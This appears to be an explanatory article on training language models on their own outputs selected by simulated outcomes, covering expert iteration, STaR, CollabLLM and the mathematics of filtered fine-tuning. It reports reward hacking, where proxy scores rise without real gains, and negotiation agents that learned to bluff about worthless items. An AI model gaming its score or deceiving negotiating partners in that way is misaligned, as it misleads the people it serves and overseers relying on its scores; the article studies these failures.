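# Training language models on their own outputs selected by simulated outcomes, and the risk of optimising a proxy score

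## What is outcome-filtered self-training, and where does it come from?

Outcome-filtered self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it has written. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, a scoring procedure estimates how well each one would turn out, and developers train the model further on the highest-scoring outputs. The idea grew out of game-playing programs and a 2017 negotiation experiment, and versions of it are now a common step in building commercial models. Nobody has to write good answers in advance, but the method relies on the scoring procedure to identify them, and that procedure can be wrong.

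### Models, imitation and reward

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation *y*. It builds that number up from tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The software writes a reply by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different reply each time. Self-training depends on this variation because it requires different replies to choose between. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up.

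The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of texts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes those texts more probable. When people or a stronger model wrote the texts, this is imitation. The model learns what good outputs look like but gets no information about what they achieve.

Reward supplies that information. It is a number, r(x, y), that measures how good output *y* is as a response to *x*. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model (the "policy") so that its outputs earn a higher reward on average. It usually does so by drawing fresh outputs from the changing model throughout training, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes the method discussed here, which takes less compute. A frozen copy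 of the model generates a large batch of outputs, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on them, weighting each output by its reward. This training maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*. If the reward is always 0 or 1, outputs with a reward of 0 contribute nothing, so the model learns to imitate only its own successful outputs.

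Many of the relevant experiments use preference optimisation, which also learns from the failures. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and its best-known form raises the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the other (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *V-STaR*).

### The loop

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Can you help me with something for my sister's wedding?" The assistant can write a text straight away or ask a question first. Here is how one round of training might go, with invented numbers.

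1. The model writes several candidates. Here there are four: two complete wedding speeches, one short question ("A speech, a card or a reading?") and one message containing six questions.
2. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the person, and the conversation runs on to its end or for a fixed number of turns. One such continuation is a rollout. Chance affects both sides of the conversation, so each candidate gets three rollouts. In one the simulated person wants a speech, and in the other two a verse for a card.
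3. A scorer turns each rollout into a number: 1 if the person ends up with a text they can use, 0 if not. Each speech succeeds once in three. The short question succeeds every time. The six questions succeed twice, because one simulated person loses patience.
4. The short question has the highest average, so it stays and the other three candidates go.
5. Fine-tuning on this prompt and reply, along with thousands of other selected pairs, makes the model more likely to ask a short question when a request is vague.
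6. The fine-tuned model writes the candidates for the next round.

The short question contains nothing that the person could read out at a wedding. A scorer that looked only at the first reply would have had good reason to prefer a speech, and the rollouts are what reveal the question's value. (Multiturn-aware rewards, a more recent technique, score replies on this principle.)

Developers choose how many candidates to sample and which to keep. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, covers the sample, score and fine-tune part of the loop under the name "rejection sampling". It reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. It also distinguishes keeping the top candidate for each prompt from pooling all the candidates and keeping the highest scores overall. In its worked example of five prompts with four candidates each, the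 pooled rule keeps two candidates from one prompt and none from another whose best score was 0.6. If vague requests to an assistant tend to score lower than clear ones, pooling could remove from the training set the cases in which asking a clarifying question first is useful.

A developer can also stop after step 4 and send the highest-scoring candidate to the user. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates, and it leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on the selected outputs changes the model, so the selection also affects what it generates later. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 fine-tuning examples for its reasoning model R1.

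### Hex, bargaining and arithmetic

Training on the results of simulation comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, explored promising lines more, and played the move it had explored most. The "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict how the search had divided its simulated games among the possible moves. The network then guided the next search, which found better moves for the network to train on.

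Two measurements explain why repeated rounds kept improving the program. The trained network alone only about matched the plain search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave the unguided search a win rate of only 56%. Ordinary imitation stops near the level of its expert, but here each round produced a better expert to imitate. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, with 10,000 search iterations on each side. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, used an independently developed version of the same algorithm.

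Hex suits this method because its rules define exactly how each move changes the board and who has won. Conversation has no such rules, as became clear the same year when *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) applied simulation to bargaining. Two parties had to divide between five and seven items (books, hats and balls). Each party had its own private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these dialogues between people and trained a model to imitate them, but the model, though it wrote fluent English, gave in too easily.

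Their remedy when choosing a message was the dialogue rollout. The model wrote 10 candidate messages and, for each, simulated the rest of the negotiation five times, playing both sides. It averaged the points from the simulated deals, reducing the points for deals the two sides might not have agreed on, and sent the candidate with the highest average. This covers only steps 1 to 4 of the loop, because the rollouts were used to choose messages and not to update the model.

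In a separate step, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. One copy negotiated against another and adjusted its parameters according to the points it won. When the researchers let both copies change, the dialogue drifted away from human language, so they froze the partner and added one round of imitation after every four reinforcement updates.

They then tested each version against the imitation model and against people. The scores below are averages out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

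| System | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The combined system scored 2.9 points more than imitation against the simulated partner, but no more than imitation against people. It outscored the people it faced, who averaged 4.2, because it averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1 in the deals it reached. But about 43% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal, which gave both sides zero. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the simulated partner and people. The goal-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred no deal to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Rollouts alone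 scored half a point more than imitation against people, so simulating the future helped, but by much less than the simulated results indicated.

The models also pretended to want items that were worthless to them. In one dialogue the combined system, for which only the two hats had any value, opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the other side refused, it gave up four worthless books as if making a concession, took the hats and scored a perfect 10. The paper says the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. This can be explained without assuming that the system understood its partner's beliefs. The people in the original data were mostly honest, so a purely imitative model rarely bluffs. But a bluff could earn points, and the score did not account for honesty.

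*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", introduced outcome-filtered fine-tuning of a language model in close to its present form. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and an answer for each of a set of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the new model. This filter excluded questions that the model got wrong, so they added "rationalisation", in which they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training.

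On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model trained with STaR reached 72.5% accuracy. When fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, the same model reached 60.0% and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0%. On grade-school mathematics problems, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.7%.

STaR's filter can accept bad reasoning. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model that guesses will be right about 20% of the time, and the reasoning before a lucky guess goes into the training set as a success. A bad output that the scorer accepts is called a false acceptance. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperature to collect more correct answers, more of those answers followed from wrong reasoning, and training on them gave worse models. On arithmetic, the written working became meaningless. The hints used in rationalisation carry a similar risk.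 In preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, a later method related to STaR, Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

Singh and colleagues also show that expert iteration and STaR are both cases of a procedure that alternates between generating better-than-average samples and fine-tuning on them. Expert iteration finds these samples by searching through simulated futures, while STaR finds them by checking answers.

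### Where the score comes from

A score is most reliable when it is based on a checkable answer. A mathematics problem has a known result, and a program passes or fails its tests. These checks take little effort and are hard to dispute, but they cover only tasks that have an answer key, and STaR found that a right answer can pass even when the reasoning behind it is worthless.

A judge model is a language model prompted to rate outputs or conversations. It can grade almost anything, including work that has no answer key, such as a wedding speech. The grade then depends on the qualities the judge tends to score highly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge with no grounding in real results can drift towards rewarding fluency over outcome.

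Scoring an output by a simulated future estimates what the output leads to, which is closer to what people want to know. Something still has to assess how the rollout ended. In the bargaining game, that was a count of points. For the wedding request, a judge model would probably read and assess the finished conversation, and its mistakes would add to the simulator's.

Whichever of these a developer uses, the loop runs on a proxy score, a number that stands in for the result people care about (the true outcome). The true outcome usually never enters training. A reply may score well because it would help a real person or because the simulated person was easily satisfied, and fine-tuning makes it more probable in either case. If the score was wrong, the next round of candidates comes from a model that already leans towards the mistake. Selection alone can therefore raise the proxy score in ways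 that do not improve the true outcome, without any intent on the model's part. This is called gaming the score or, in most of the literature, reward hacking.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, he wrote of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Under Goodhart's law, the model does get better at what the score measures, even on new examples, but the score measures something slightly different from the intended goal.

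One example is *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reinforcement learning study of legal reasoning models. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Fine-tuning on filtered outputs is a different method, but its selection step can have the same problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model does damage under best-of-N sampling as well as under reinforcement learning.

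Some proxies remain useful even under strong selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses this mathematically by comparing how often the true goal and the proxy's error take extreme values. If extreme values of the goal are more common, picking the highest scorers continues to yield good ones. As extreme errors become more common, further selection stops helping and eventually makes the true result worse, because the top of the ranking fills with cases whose proxy scores are far too high.

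## How is an output scored by simulating what happens next?

The 2017 bargaining experiment used rollouts to choose which message to send, without updating the model. CollabLLM, a method from Stanford University, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, uses rollouts to score an assistant's replies and then trains the assistant on the scores. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots are passive because their rewards rate each reply by itself, before the conversation continues, and so favour a finished draft over a question. The project page for *CollabLLM* (2025) quotes an example from the journalist Casey Newton, who asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator for help buying groceries. Operator started looking for milk at shops in Des Moines, Iowa, without asking for an address or a shopping list.

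### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM scores a reply by the average quality of the conversations that could follow it. In slightly simplified notation, the multiturn-aware reward is:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R*(h + m + f | g) ]

Here *m* is the candidate reply, *h* is the conversation so far and *g* is the user's goal. The future, *f*, is everything both sides write after the reply. R* scores the whole conversation, and E averages this score over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The method estimates this average from a few rollouts.

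The simulated future includes the assistant's own later replies, so a clarifying question scores well only if the assistant uses the answer well. The same question can therefore score higher for a strong model than for a weak one.

Other methods for training on long conversations often score a finished conversation and credit every reply in it, including the bad ones. CollabLLM instead branches the conversation at one point. Every branch has the same history but a different reply, so a difference between the branches' average scores reflects the reply, plus chance. Wu and colleagues call this estimating a causal effect, though the effect is on a simulated user.

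The conversation-level score R* has three parts:

R* ≈ task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Task success compares the latest version of the assistant's work with a reference. For code, this means running tests. For mathematics, a judge model checks the final answer against the known one. For documents, the BLEU metric counts the short word sequences that the text shares with a reference article.

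The second part is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write, up to a maximum of 1. Wu and colleagues set λ at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics. A conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore loses 0.2 points if it is about a document and 1 point if it is about code. On code and mathematics, tokens beyond 2,000 add nothing to the penalty.

The third part is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that, among other things, "asks all relevant questions". An assistant can therefore gain points by asking questions even when the answers do not improve the work.

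### The simulated user and the window

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user and is given a goal that the assistant cannot see. In the document task, the goal is a complete article from the website Medium, and the simulated user must steer the assistant towards something like it without copying it into the chat. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) adapted the procedure to film recommendation. The goal was a particular film, and the simulated user stopped once the assistant recommended it or after five turns.

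Wu and colleagues instruct the simulator to begin with vague or incomplete requests, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat when it has what it needs or the assistant cannot help. The simulator must also provide details when the assistant asks for them. These instructions reward clarifying questions, which draw out information missing from the first request. The same formula would favour different replies if the simulated user explained everything at the start or ignored questions. Tests with people are needed to show how closely they match the simulator.

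Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so a window, *w*, limits how many further turns are simulated. One turn is a message from the user and a reply from the assistant. Wu and colleagues used a window of two turns and three rollouts per reply in all their tasks. If a question starts to help only in the third turn after it, its score does not include that benefit.

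One of the paper's examples shows how simulating future turns affects the score. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words using the NLTK programming library. The first reply is finished code, but it also removes punctuation and common words, which the user did not ask for. The second asks which word-splitting tool the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness scored the code higher. Both replies scored zero on task success, since the code was wrong and the second reply contained none. With the token penalty and interactivity rating added, but still no simulated turns, the second reply scored slightly higher. Its lead grew considerably once the score included simulated turns, because the simulated user's answers led to a correct program within the window.

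The value of asking questions depends on the objective. According to the *CollabLLM* project page, repeated questions are inefficient in most tasks but essential in the game Twenty Questions.

### Two replies, three rollouts

The numbers in this example are invented. A simulated user asks for a text about optimism. Reply A is a full essay, and reply B asks about tone and length. Each reply gets three rollouts, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token.

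| Reply | Rollout | Similarity to the goal | Judge's rating | Tokens | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (essay) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A (essay) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A (essay) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B (question) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| B (question) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B (question) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

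A averages 0.47 and B 0.57, so training would favour B. But B's documents were slightly less similar to the goal than A's (0.33 against 0.35 on average), and B won mainly on the judge's rating. Similarity and the rating have equal weight in the sum, but the rating varied more between the replies, so it determined the ranking. The same can happen in practice. verl's *Recipe*, an open-source version of CollabLLM that Wu helped to produce, gives accuracy and interactivity a default weight of 1 each, which developers can change.

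B's scores run from 0.25 to 0.85, so three other rollouts could easily have put A ahead. Suppose that B really is better by 0.10 on average, and that the scores of single rollouts scatter around each reply's average with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the chance that *n* rollouts per reply rank the two the wrong way round is:

P(wrong) = Φ( −(0.10 / 0.20) × √(n / 2) )

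where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With three rollouts each, the wrong reply wins 27% of the time. With 12 it wins 11% of the time, and with 30 about 3%. Over thousands of comparisons these errors partly cancel, since the better kind of reply still wins more often than it loses.

Picking the best of many candidates adds another distortion. If eight equally good replies with the same scatter get three rollouts each, the highest of the eight averages will exceed the true value by about 0.16, because the reply with the luckiest rollouts ranks first. More rollouts reduce this error, but they don't reduce one that repeats in every rollout, such as the error from a judge that always overrates questions.

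Wu and colleagues publish figures that give some idea of the real spread. In the document data, the replies they chose averaged 0.312 (standard deviation 0.104) and the ones they rejected averaged 0.246 (0.113). For code, the averages were 0.494 and 0.207, with standard deviations of 0.621 and 0.763. These deviations overstate the noise within one comparison because they also include differences between tasks. The gap between the averages overstates how much better the chosen replies are, because sorting replies by score produces a gap even when they are equally good. If two equally good replies each had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in their average score, sorting them would produce the whole document gap of 0.066.

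### What the rollouts cost

The number of simulated messages for one point in a conversation is:

candidates × rollouts × turns × 2

The number of simulated messages is the number of candidates times the rollouts per candidate times the turns in the window, doubled because both sides write a message in each turn. Four candidates with three rollouts each and a window of two turns require 48 messages and give the judge 12 conversations to rate. As the window grows, computation rises faster than the message count because the model has to process a longer history for each new message.

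The training sets for CollabLLM contain 1,500 conversations with 7,457 turns in total. Assuming four candidates per turn, generating the sets would take about 358,000 simulated messages. Training that scores fresh outputs from the changing model has to keep running new simulations. Greater accuracy also requires more simulation, since halving the noise in an average takes four times as many rollouts.

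Wu and colleagues chose a window of two to balance performance and cost. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes CollabLLM as reinforcement learning with forward sampling and proposes implicit rewards for individual turns as an alternative.

### Results in simulation

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and trained four versions of it.

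The simplest version used supervised fine-tuning on top-ranked replies written by GPT-4o. It looks most like outcome-filtered self-training, but the small model was imitating a stronger model's filtered outputs, not learning from its own. The second version, "offline" direct preference optimisation (DPO), used ready-made pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies from the same source. The third, "online" DPO, continued from the offline DPO model with replies that the model wrote and scored during training. The fourth continued from the supervised fine-tuned model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

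The table compares them with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions and be proactive. BLEU and interactivity are scored from 0 to 100.

| Version | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: pass rate | Code: interactivity | Maths: accuracy | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3% | 22.0 | 11.0% | 44.0 |
| Untrained, proactive prompt | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0% | 33.7 | 12.5% | 46.0 |
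| Fine-tuned on top-ranked replies | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7% | 42.0 | 13.5% | 58.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3% | 46.7 | 15.5% | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0% | 52.0 | 16.5% | 60.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0% | 40.7 | 13.0% | 52.0 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved on the better baseline by 18.5% in task success and 46.3% in interactivity, averaged over the three tasks. These are relative gains on low scores. On 200 mathematics problems, online DPO solved 33 and the prompted model solved 25. On 600 coding problems, the pass rates correspond to 78 solved by online DPO and 66 by the prompted model. If the two sets of runs were independent, each gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so neither is strong evidence alone, but the consistent direction of the gains across tasks is stronger evidence.

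Fine-tuning on top-ranked replies gained less than online DPO on every measure of quality. Its BLEU score for task success was 35.2, compared with 35.0 for a good prompt. The experiment did not include a model trained on unfiltered GPT-4o conversations, so this small gain could come from the filter or from the stronger teacher.

Interactivity rose much more than document similarity. The interactivity rating on documents doubled from 46 for the untrained model to 92 for online DPO, while BLEU, the similarity score, rose from 32.2 to 36.8. Online DPO had the highest interactivity rating on all three tasks, but PPO wrote the documents closest to the goal and passed more of the coding tests.

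The choice of judge affects how informative the interactivity figures are. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave the ratings in the tests. Wu and colleagues do not name the judge used in training, and their appendix contains only one set of instructions for rating interactivity. If those instructions were used for both, the test measured how well the model had learned the criterion it was trained on. A different test judge would then guard against one judge's biases but not against a flaw in the shared instructions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing.

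In an ablation, *CollabLLM* (2025) compared six rewards for training on the document task. Three scored only the immediate reply, using a helpfulness rating, task success, or task success combined with the token penalty and the interactivity rating. The other three simulated one, two or three turns. The paper concludes that simulating turns improved document similarity, length and interactivity. However, all six versions scored between about 36.5 and 37.3 on BLEU, the measure of similarity, compared with 32.2 for the untrained model, so any of the six rewards produced most of that improvement. Interactivity varied more, from about 54 to 70, which suggests that looking ahead mainly changed how the assistant conducted the conversation.

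### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

The paper's abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. In the study, 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. The reported increase matches this difference of 17.6 percentage points in top ratings, not a 17.6% rise in average satisfaction. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 35 points for the difference.

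Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* reports that CollabLLM's average ratings were higher than the best baseline's by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction. CollabLLM also saved 129 seconds. The paper puts the saving at 10.4% compared with the untrained model, which implies that sessions without CollabLLM took about 21 minutes.

The time saving is useful evidence because it does not depend on a judge model's opinion. But the set-up suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and were encouraged to answer the assistant's questions, so nobody could take a first draft and leave. Their comments were mixed. One praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained of having to repeat information.

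### Does the habit carry over?

Training on code changed how often the model asked for clarification on a different task. Wu and colleagues tested the online DPO version on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model. But it also asked for clarification that would have annoyed people, on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%.

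CollabLLM's habit of asking questions nearly disappeared on everyday requests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested the released model on two sets of vague requests, and it asked a question in only 3.2% and 4.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% and 1.2% for the untrained model. The paper's own reinforcement learning method raised the same base model to 76.6% and 82.0%. The paper attributes the difference to CollabLLM being trained on specific tasks such as editing and coding, whereas these requests were open-ended.

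Two other papers compare CollabLLM with their own methods. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) repeated the document test on 50 articles with CollabLLM's simulator design. CollabLLM scored 48.0 for interactivity, far below the 92.0 its best version scored in the original test. DiscoverLLM's method, which combines supervised fine-tuning and DPO, did better than CollabLLM in this repeat. The drop does not show that the original result was wrong, because the runs used different articles and possibly different settings. *CLEAT* (2026) rebuilt CollabLLM on the smaller model Qwen3-4B, using preference optimisation on fixed pairs. In one clarification test, this version and ACT, an earlier preference method, both reached about 45% accuracy. In another, it recovered 56.4% of the missing instructions, compared with 51.2% for ACT and 67.6% for CLEAT.

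### Scoring a question by the answers it makes possible

Evidence that looking ahead helps is clearer when the outcome is a short factual answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses questions for which human annotators recorded one or more correct answers. For example, a question about "football" can have different answers depending on which sport the person means.

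The model wrote six clarifying questions for each query. For every recorded answer, the researchers simulated a user who expected that answer and replied to the clarifying question accordingly. Another model then used the reply to answer the query. The score was the share of simulated users who received the answer they expected. With three simulated users, a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for two of them scores 2/3, and a direct answer that suits only one scores 1/3.

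The researchers trained on pairs of clarifying questions with DPO. They repeated this with the same candidates ranked in different ways, which isolates the effect of the score. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. Another used the probability that the model assigned to the expected answers after the clarification, as in the earlier method STaR-GATE. The table gives F1, which rises when more of the model's answers are right and when it finds more of the expected answers.

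| How the candidate questions were ranked | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Probability of the expected answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Share of users who got their answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by later answers beat the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as an improvement of about 5%. Llama 3 did slightly worse with the single-reply ranking than with no ranking. They also used different simulators for training and testing, partly to avoid rewarding a model for learning patterns specific to one simulator.

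Deciding when to ask was harder. The researchers trained another version that could also answer directly, and broke ties in favour of the direct answer to discourage needless questions. With Llama 2, this version answered 44% of queries directly and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of queries was chosen at random for direct answers. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

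The gains from asking clarifying questions were also suspiciously broad. Compared with giving a single direct answer, the best question-asking models gained 11 to 13 points on ambiguous queries and 12 to 15 points on queries with only one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarification helps models recover correct answers in general, but the gains may also arise because the simulated user has access to the answer. In testing, the researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can strongly hint at it without naming it. For example, a model asked who won a certain final could ask whether the winner was a European or a South American team. The simulator can answer that and narrow the search, whereas a person who needed to ask who won probably could not.

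## What does training on the highest scorers do to a model, and what changes when the score is wrong?

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs pushes a model towards a specific probability distribution. Working out that distribution shows why the method raises the score, and predicts two ways training can go wrong when the scorer makes mistakes. A fixed share of errors can survive every round, or the model can get worse while its score keeps rising.

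### The filtered distribution

Take a single prompt *x*. The model writes output *y* with probability p(y | x), and the scorer accepts it with probability a(x, y). For a unit test, a(x, y) is either 0 or 1. For a score from rollouts it usually lies in between, because the same reply can satisfy one simulated user and annoy the next. Among the accepted outputs, the probability of *y* is:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × a(x, y) / Z(x)

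Z(x), the sum of p × a over all possible outputs, is the share of the model's outputs that the scorer accepts. Dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers vague requests with a question 20% of the time and with a finished draft 80% of the time. The scorer accepts 90% of the questions and 30% of the drafts. Accepted questions then make up 18% of all outputs and accepted drafts 24%, for a total of 42%. Questions are therefore 18/42 of the training set, or 43%. Their share has more than doubled, but drafts are still the majority because the model wrote four times as many drafts as questions.

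Fine-tuning by maximum likelihood makes the training outputs as probable as possible. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that this is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between the filtered distribution q and the model. Cross-entropy measures mismatch and is lowest when the model matches q, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model would reproduce q exactly.

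Easy prompts contribute more accepted outputs than hard ones and can crowd them out. Singh and colleagues limited this in ReST-EM, their filtered fine-tuning method. They sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per coding problem, but trained on at most 10 correct solutions to each.

### Why the score goes up

If an accepted output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is the acceptance rate Z. Singh and colleagues derive a lower bound on its logarithm. For any distribution q over outputs:

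log Z = log Σ q × (p × a / q) ≥ Σ q × log(p × a / q)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Each round of training then raises the right-hand side in two steps:

1. Generating and filtering keeps the model p fixed and picks the best q, which is the filtered distribution. For that choice, p × a / q equals Z for every accepted output, so the two sides are equal.
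2. Fine-tuning keeps q fixed and changes p. The only part of the bound that depends on p is Σ q × log p, the quantity that ordinary fine-tuning maximises.

At the start of the second step, the bound equals log Z. If fine-tuning makes outputs from the filtered distribution more probable on average, the bound rises, and the new model's log Z is at least as high as the bound. The acceptance rate therefore cannot fall, even if the fit is imperfect. However, a finite training set only approximates the filtered distribution.

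Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar result by another route. They write the new model's expected reward as an average over outputs from the old one, multiplying each output's reward by the ratio u = p_new / p_old. Since u is never less than 1 + log u:

expected reward ≥ Σ p_old × a × log p_new + a constant

The sum on the right is again the fine-tuning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the same proof step by step and states that the old model must assign nonzero probability to everything the new model can write for the proof to hold.

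The two sides of u ≥ 1 + log u are equal when u is 1, differ by 0.31 when u is 2, and differ by 6.7 when u is 10. So the guarantee weakens as the model moves away from the one that wrote the data, which is a reason to generate new candidates every round. In the example with questions and drafts, a perfect fit raises the acceptance rate from 42% to 56%, while both bounds guarantee only about 48%.

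Qin and Springenberg tighten their bound by reweighting the training examples as the model changes, and a model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A tighter bound makes training follow the scorer more closely, which helps only if the scores are right.

Filtered fine-tuning is also closely related to reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) compares it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that nudges the model towards each output in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and outputs drawn from the current model, the two methods change the parameters in the same direction. The REINFORCE step equals the filtered fine-tuning step multiplied by the share of outputs accepted. The methods differ after the first step, when REINFORCE trains on new outputs. Experiments with reinforcement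 learning are therefore informative about filtered fine-tuning, but their numerical results don't apply to it directly.

Preference optimisation is less closely related to filtered fine-tuning because it also learns from rejected outputs. Le Roux and colleagues point out that DPO can improve its objective while the preferred output becomes less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls more. Filtered fine-tuning stays stable because it ignores failures. An objective that rewards pushing the probability of failures in a fixed batch towards zero has no upper limit and can wreck the model. The drawback of ignoring failures is that the model stays closer to the one that generated the data and needs new samples sooner.

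### How far selection moves a model

The effect of best-of-N depends on how outputs rank, because it has no pass mark. Let *u* be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of N outputs falls below *u* only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives N × u^(N−1), the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an output at position *u*. This factor is largest at the top of the ranking, where it equals N, so no output becomes more than N times as likely as before.

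KL divergence averages the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula uses natural logarithms, so its result is in nats. For N = 4 it gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats, and for N = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the formula as exact, which is correct when no two outputs have the same score. If some outputs tie, the true divergence is smaller and the formula is an upper bound.

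A pass/fail filter can move the model further than best-of-4 while discarding the same share of outputs. If a quarter of outputs pass a unit test, keeping only those shifts the distribution by log 4, or 1.39 nats, more than twice as far as best-of-4. Best-of-4 also keeps one output in four, but it keeps the highest scorer from every batch, even when all four are bad.

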